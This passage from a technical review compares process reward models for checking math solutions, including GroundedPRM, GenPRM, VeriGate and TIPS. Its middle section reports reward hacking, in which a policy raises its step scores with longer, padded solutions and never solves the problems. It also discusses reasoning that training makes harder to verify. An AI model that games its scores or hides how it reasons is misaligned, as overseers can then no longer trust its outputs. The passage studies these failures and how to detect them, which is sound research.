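GroundedPRM scores steps without Wolfram Alpha, so its arithmetic is no more exact than any other small language model's. In the problem about a fraction between 5/9 and 4/7, it equates 19/34 with 1/2 and also places 15/30 within the range, although 15/30 is 0.5 and 5/9 is about 0.556. It rules out 15/30 only because 15 and 30 have a common factor. It then places 16/31, about 0.516, above 5/9, but corrects that mistake.

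Fan and colleagues had two annotators read a different reward model's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions to measure how often its explanations were wrong. The model located the first error in 47 solutions but explained it accurately in only 38 of those. About one in five correctly located errors therefore came with a faulty explanation, which matters if a student or another model will act on that explanation.

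### Running code at scoring time

A developer who wants exact calculations from the finished reward model can give it a tool to use while it scores. The reward model in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an analysis of each step, checks it with a short Python program, and gives the probability that the step is right. The system can repeat this several times and average the probabilities.

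GenPRM uses rollouts to label its training data. It divides the share of continuations that succeed after a step by the share that succeeded before it, and marks the step right if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the fraction problem, three of eight continuations succeeded from the faulty line 5. If seven of eight had succeeded from line 4, the ratio would be 3/7, or about 0.43, and line 5 would be marked wrong, whereas a hard label would mark it right. GenPRM then kept only the samples whose labels agreed with an LLM judge, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 samples.

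The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with a single pass and 80.5 with eight passes. These scores don't show that rollout labels are better than GroundedPRM's, because GenPRM started from a model already trained to reason at length on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations GenPRM was trained on.

The researchers also switched parts of the process off at scoring time, still with eight passes:

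| What GenPRM does for each step | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and a program, but doesn't run it | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and a program, and runs it | 80.5 |
| Writes only a program, but doesn't run it | 61.5 |
| Writes only a program, and runs it | 66.5 |

Running the program added 5 points when the model wrote no analysis, but only 0.6 when it did. Presumably the written analysis already gets most of the calculations right, and a short program wouldn't expose most of the errors it misses. The breakdown in the longer version of the paper, *GenPRM* (2025), fits this explanation. Adding and running a program raised the score on GSM8K from 78.8 to 81.0, but left the score on OlympiadBench almost unchanged, at 78.4 compared with 78.7.

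The method takes a lot of compute. To build the training set, Zhao and Liu's team sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and between 32 and 128 continuations per step. At scoring time, every step needs an analysis, a program and a run of that program, and eight passes take eight times the compute. On AMC23, a majority vote over more solutions was more accurate than GenPRM for the same number of tokens, unless that number was large.

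GenPRM's written feedback may partly make up for that drawback. Over three rounds of revision based on its comments, Gemma-3-12B improved from 48.9% to 55.4% on four benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B from 42.4% to 47.5%. When the models criticised their own work instead, they reached 50.8% and 41.4%, respectively.

### Training a model against the scores

Scoring finished solutions is a fairly safe use of a reward model, but in reinforcement learning, the model that solves the problems (the policy) can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with GroundedPRM to future work.

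Training a policy on a reward model's step scores can work much worse than rewarding only correct final answers. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to maximise the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward model that the Alibaba team trained on agreement-filtered labels. The policy solved 14.2% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 39.8% when only correct final answers were rewarded. With a 7-billion-parameter policy the gap was slight, at 61.0% compared with 61.7%.

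In a separate run on problems that the small policy had failed at every attempt, the reward model's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. Low accuracy is expected on such problems, but the rising scores show that the policy was learning to score higher without solving them. Its high-scoring wrong solutions were longer than the low-scoring ones, had more steps, and overused certain stock words.

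The problem showed up when the policy's solutions were scored with a second reward model, Math-Shepherd's. They averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.51 under the reward model the policy had trained against. To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues use the step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The small policy reached 41.6% on MATH-500 with this rule and 34.0% without it.

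Neither of those reward models was trained on tool-checked labels. Such labels may add a risk of their own, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. If the developer labels unchecked steps as correct and the reward model learns never to penalize prose, a policy trained on its scores would score higher by writing "the remaining cases clearly give nothing new" than by writing an equation that might be wrong. This requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whichever solutions score higher.

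Leaving the unchecked steps out of the training data weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since the reward model is still trained on few examples of wrong prose. Using the tool's result directly as the reward has the same flaw if the policy isn't penalized for unchecked steps.

There is related evidence that training can make reasoning harder to check. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 types of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the written reasoning revealed, they deleted the answer from it and asked another model to work out the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without. If the two replies matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

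For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 types. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. The models had apparently learned to solve many of these puzzles without using their written reasoning. This is a different cause from the one in the argument above, because nothing rewarded individual steps. Adding a reward for sufficient reasoning largely fixed the problem without lowering accuracy, and a similar reward for steps that a tool can check might help here.

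A developer can also watch for the shift during training by running the tool on fresh solutions at regular intervals. If coverage falls while the reward model's scores rise, the policy's errors may be shifting to steps the tool can't check. People should then audit some of the unchecked steps, since the labels in the original audit came from solutions unlike those the policy now produces.

### Improving step verification without step labels

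The case for tool-checked labels also depends on how well a reward model can do when trained without step labels. Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS (September 2026), trains a language model to judge whether a solution's final answer is right. The model first reasons about the solution in writing, then labels each step, and finally judges the answer. It earns a reward of 1 if that judgment is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how it labelled the steps.

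The researchers expected the step labels to improve anyway, because checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer. For each solution, the model writes several responses. Training reinforces every part of the responses that do better than the group's average, including the reasoning and the step labels.

TIPS used 3,200 solutions to MATH problems to raise the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B improved from 63.8 to 77.7. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without training, scored 79.4 and 79.3, though newer models have since replaced both.

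Two control experiments support the explanation. When the researchers trained the non-thinking model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell to 62.8, so TIPS doesn't work just by making the model better at mathematics. When the model gave its labels without written reasoning, training added only 0.7 points.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what the written reasoning must contain:

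I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here Z is the written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is whether the final answer is right, and R is what the model has encoded about the solution before it starts to reason. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning carries about which steps are right. The right side is the model's initial uncertainty about whether the answer is right, minus two terms. The first is an allowance for the model's error rate P_e in judging answers, where H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The second is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right that would remain even if one knew which steps were right.

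That last term is small when flawed steps nearly always lead to wrong answers. The counts in ProcessBench, where half the solutions have correct answers, give a rough estimate of its size. Knowing whether a solution contains an error leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct on GSM8K, but 0.70 on Omni-MATH, where more than half of the solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. If a model starts at even odds that the answer is correct and then judges it perfectly, the bound guarantees about 0.9 bits on GSM8K and only 0.3 on Omni-MATH. TIPS still did well on Omni-MATH despite the weak guarantee, rising from 59.4 to 80.0.

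TIPS is a serious challenge to GroundedPRM's approach. Both methods used MATH problems with known answers, but TIPS needed no tool, no queries and less than a tenth as many samples. However, the two methods used different base models. When Fan and colleagues applied TIPS to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GroundedPRM's base model, the model quickly got better at judging final answers, but its step verification peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently learned to predict whether the answer was correct without checking the steps properly. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't have this problem.

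Step labels are easier to justify when the base model reasons poorly. They are also useful when there is no answer key, because tool checks don't need one, while TIPS can't compute its reward without it. GroundedPRM's combined reward does need an answer key, however.

Even a developer who uses TIPS could test the model on a small set of audited, tool-checked steps. Fan and colleagues could see the decline in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because ProcessBench already had human labels. They suggest stopping when final-answer accuracy levels off and responses get shorter, but these signs are indirect. For a new type of problem with no such benchmark, a few hundred labelled steps would show directly whether step verification was still improving.
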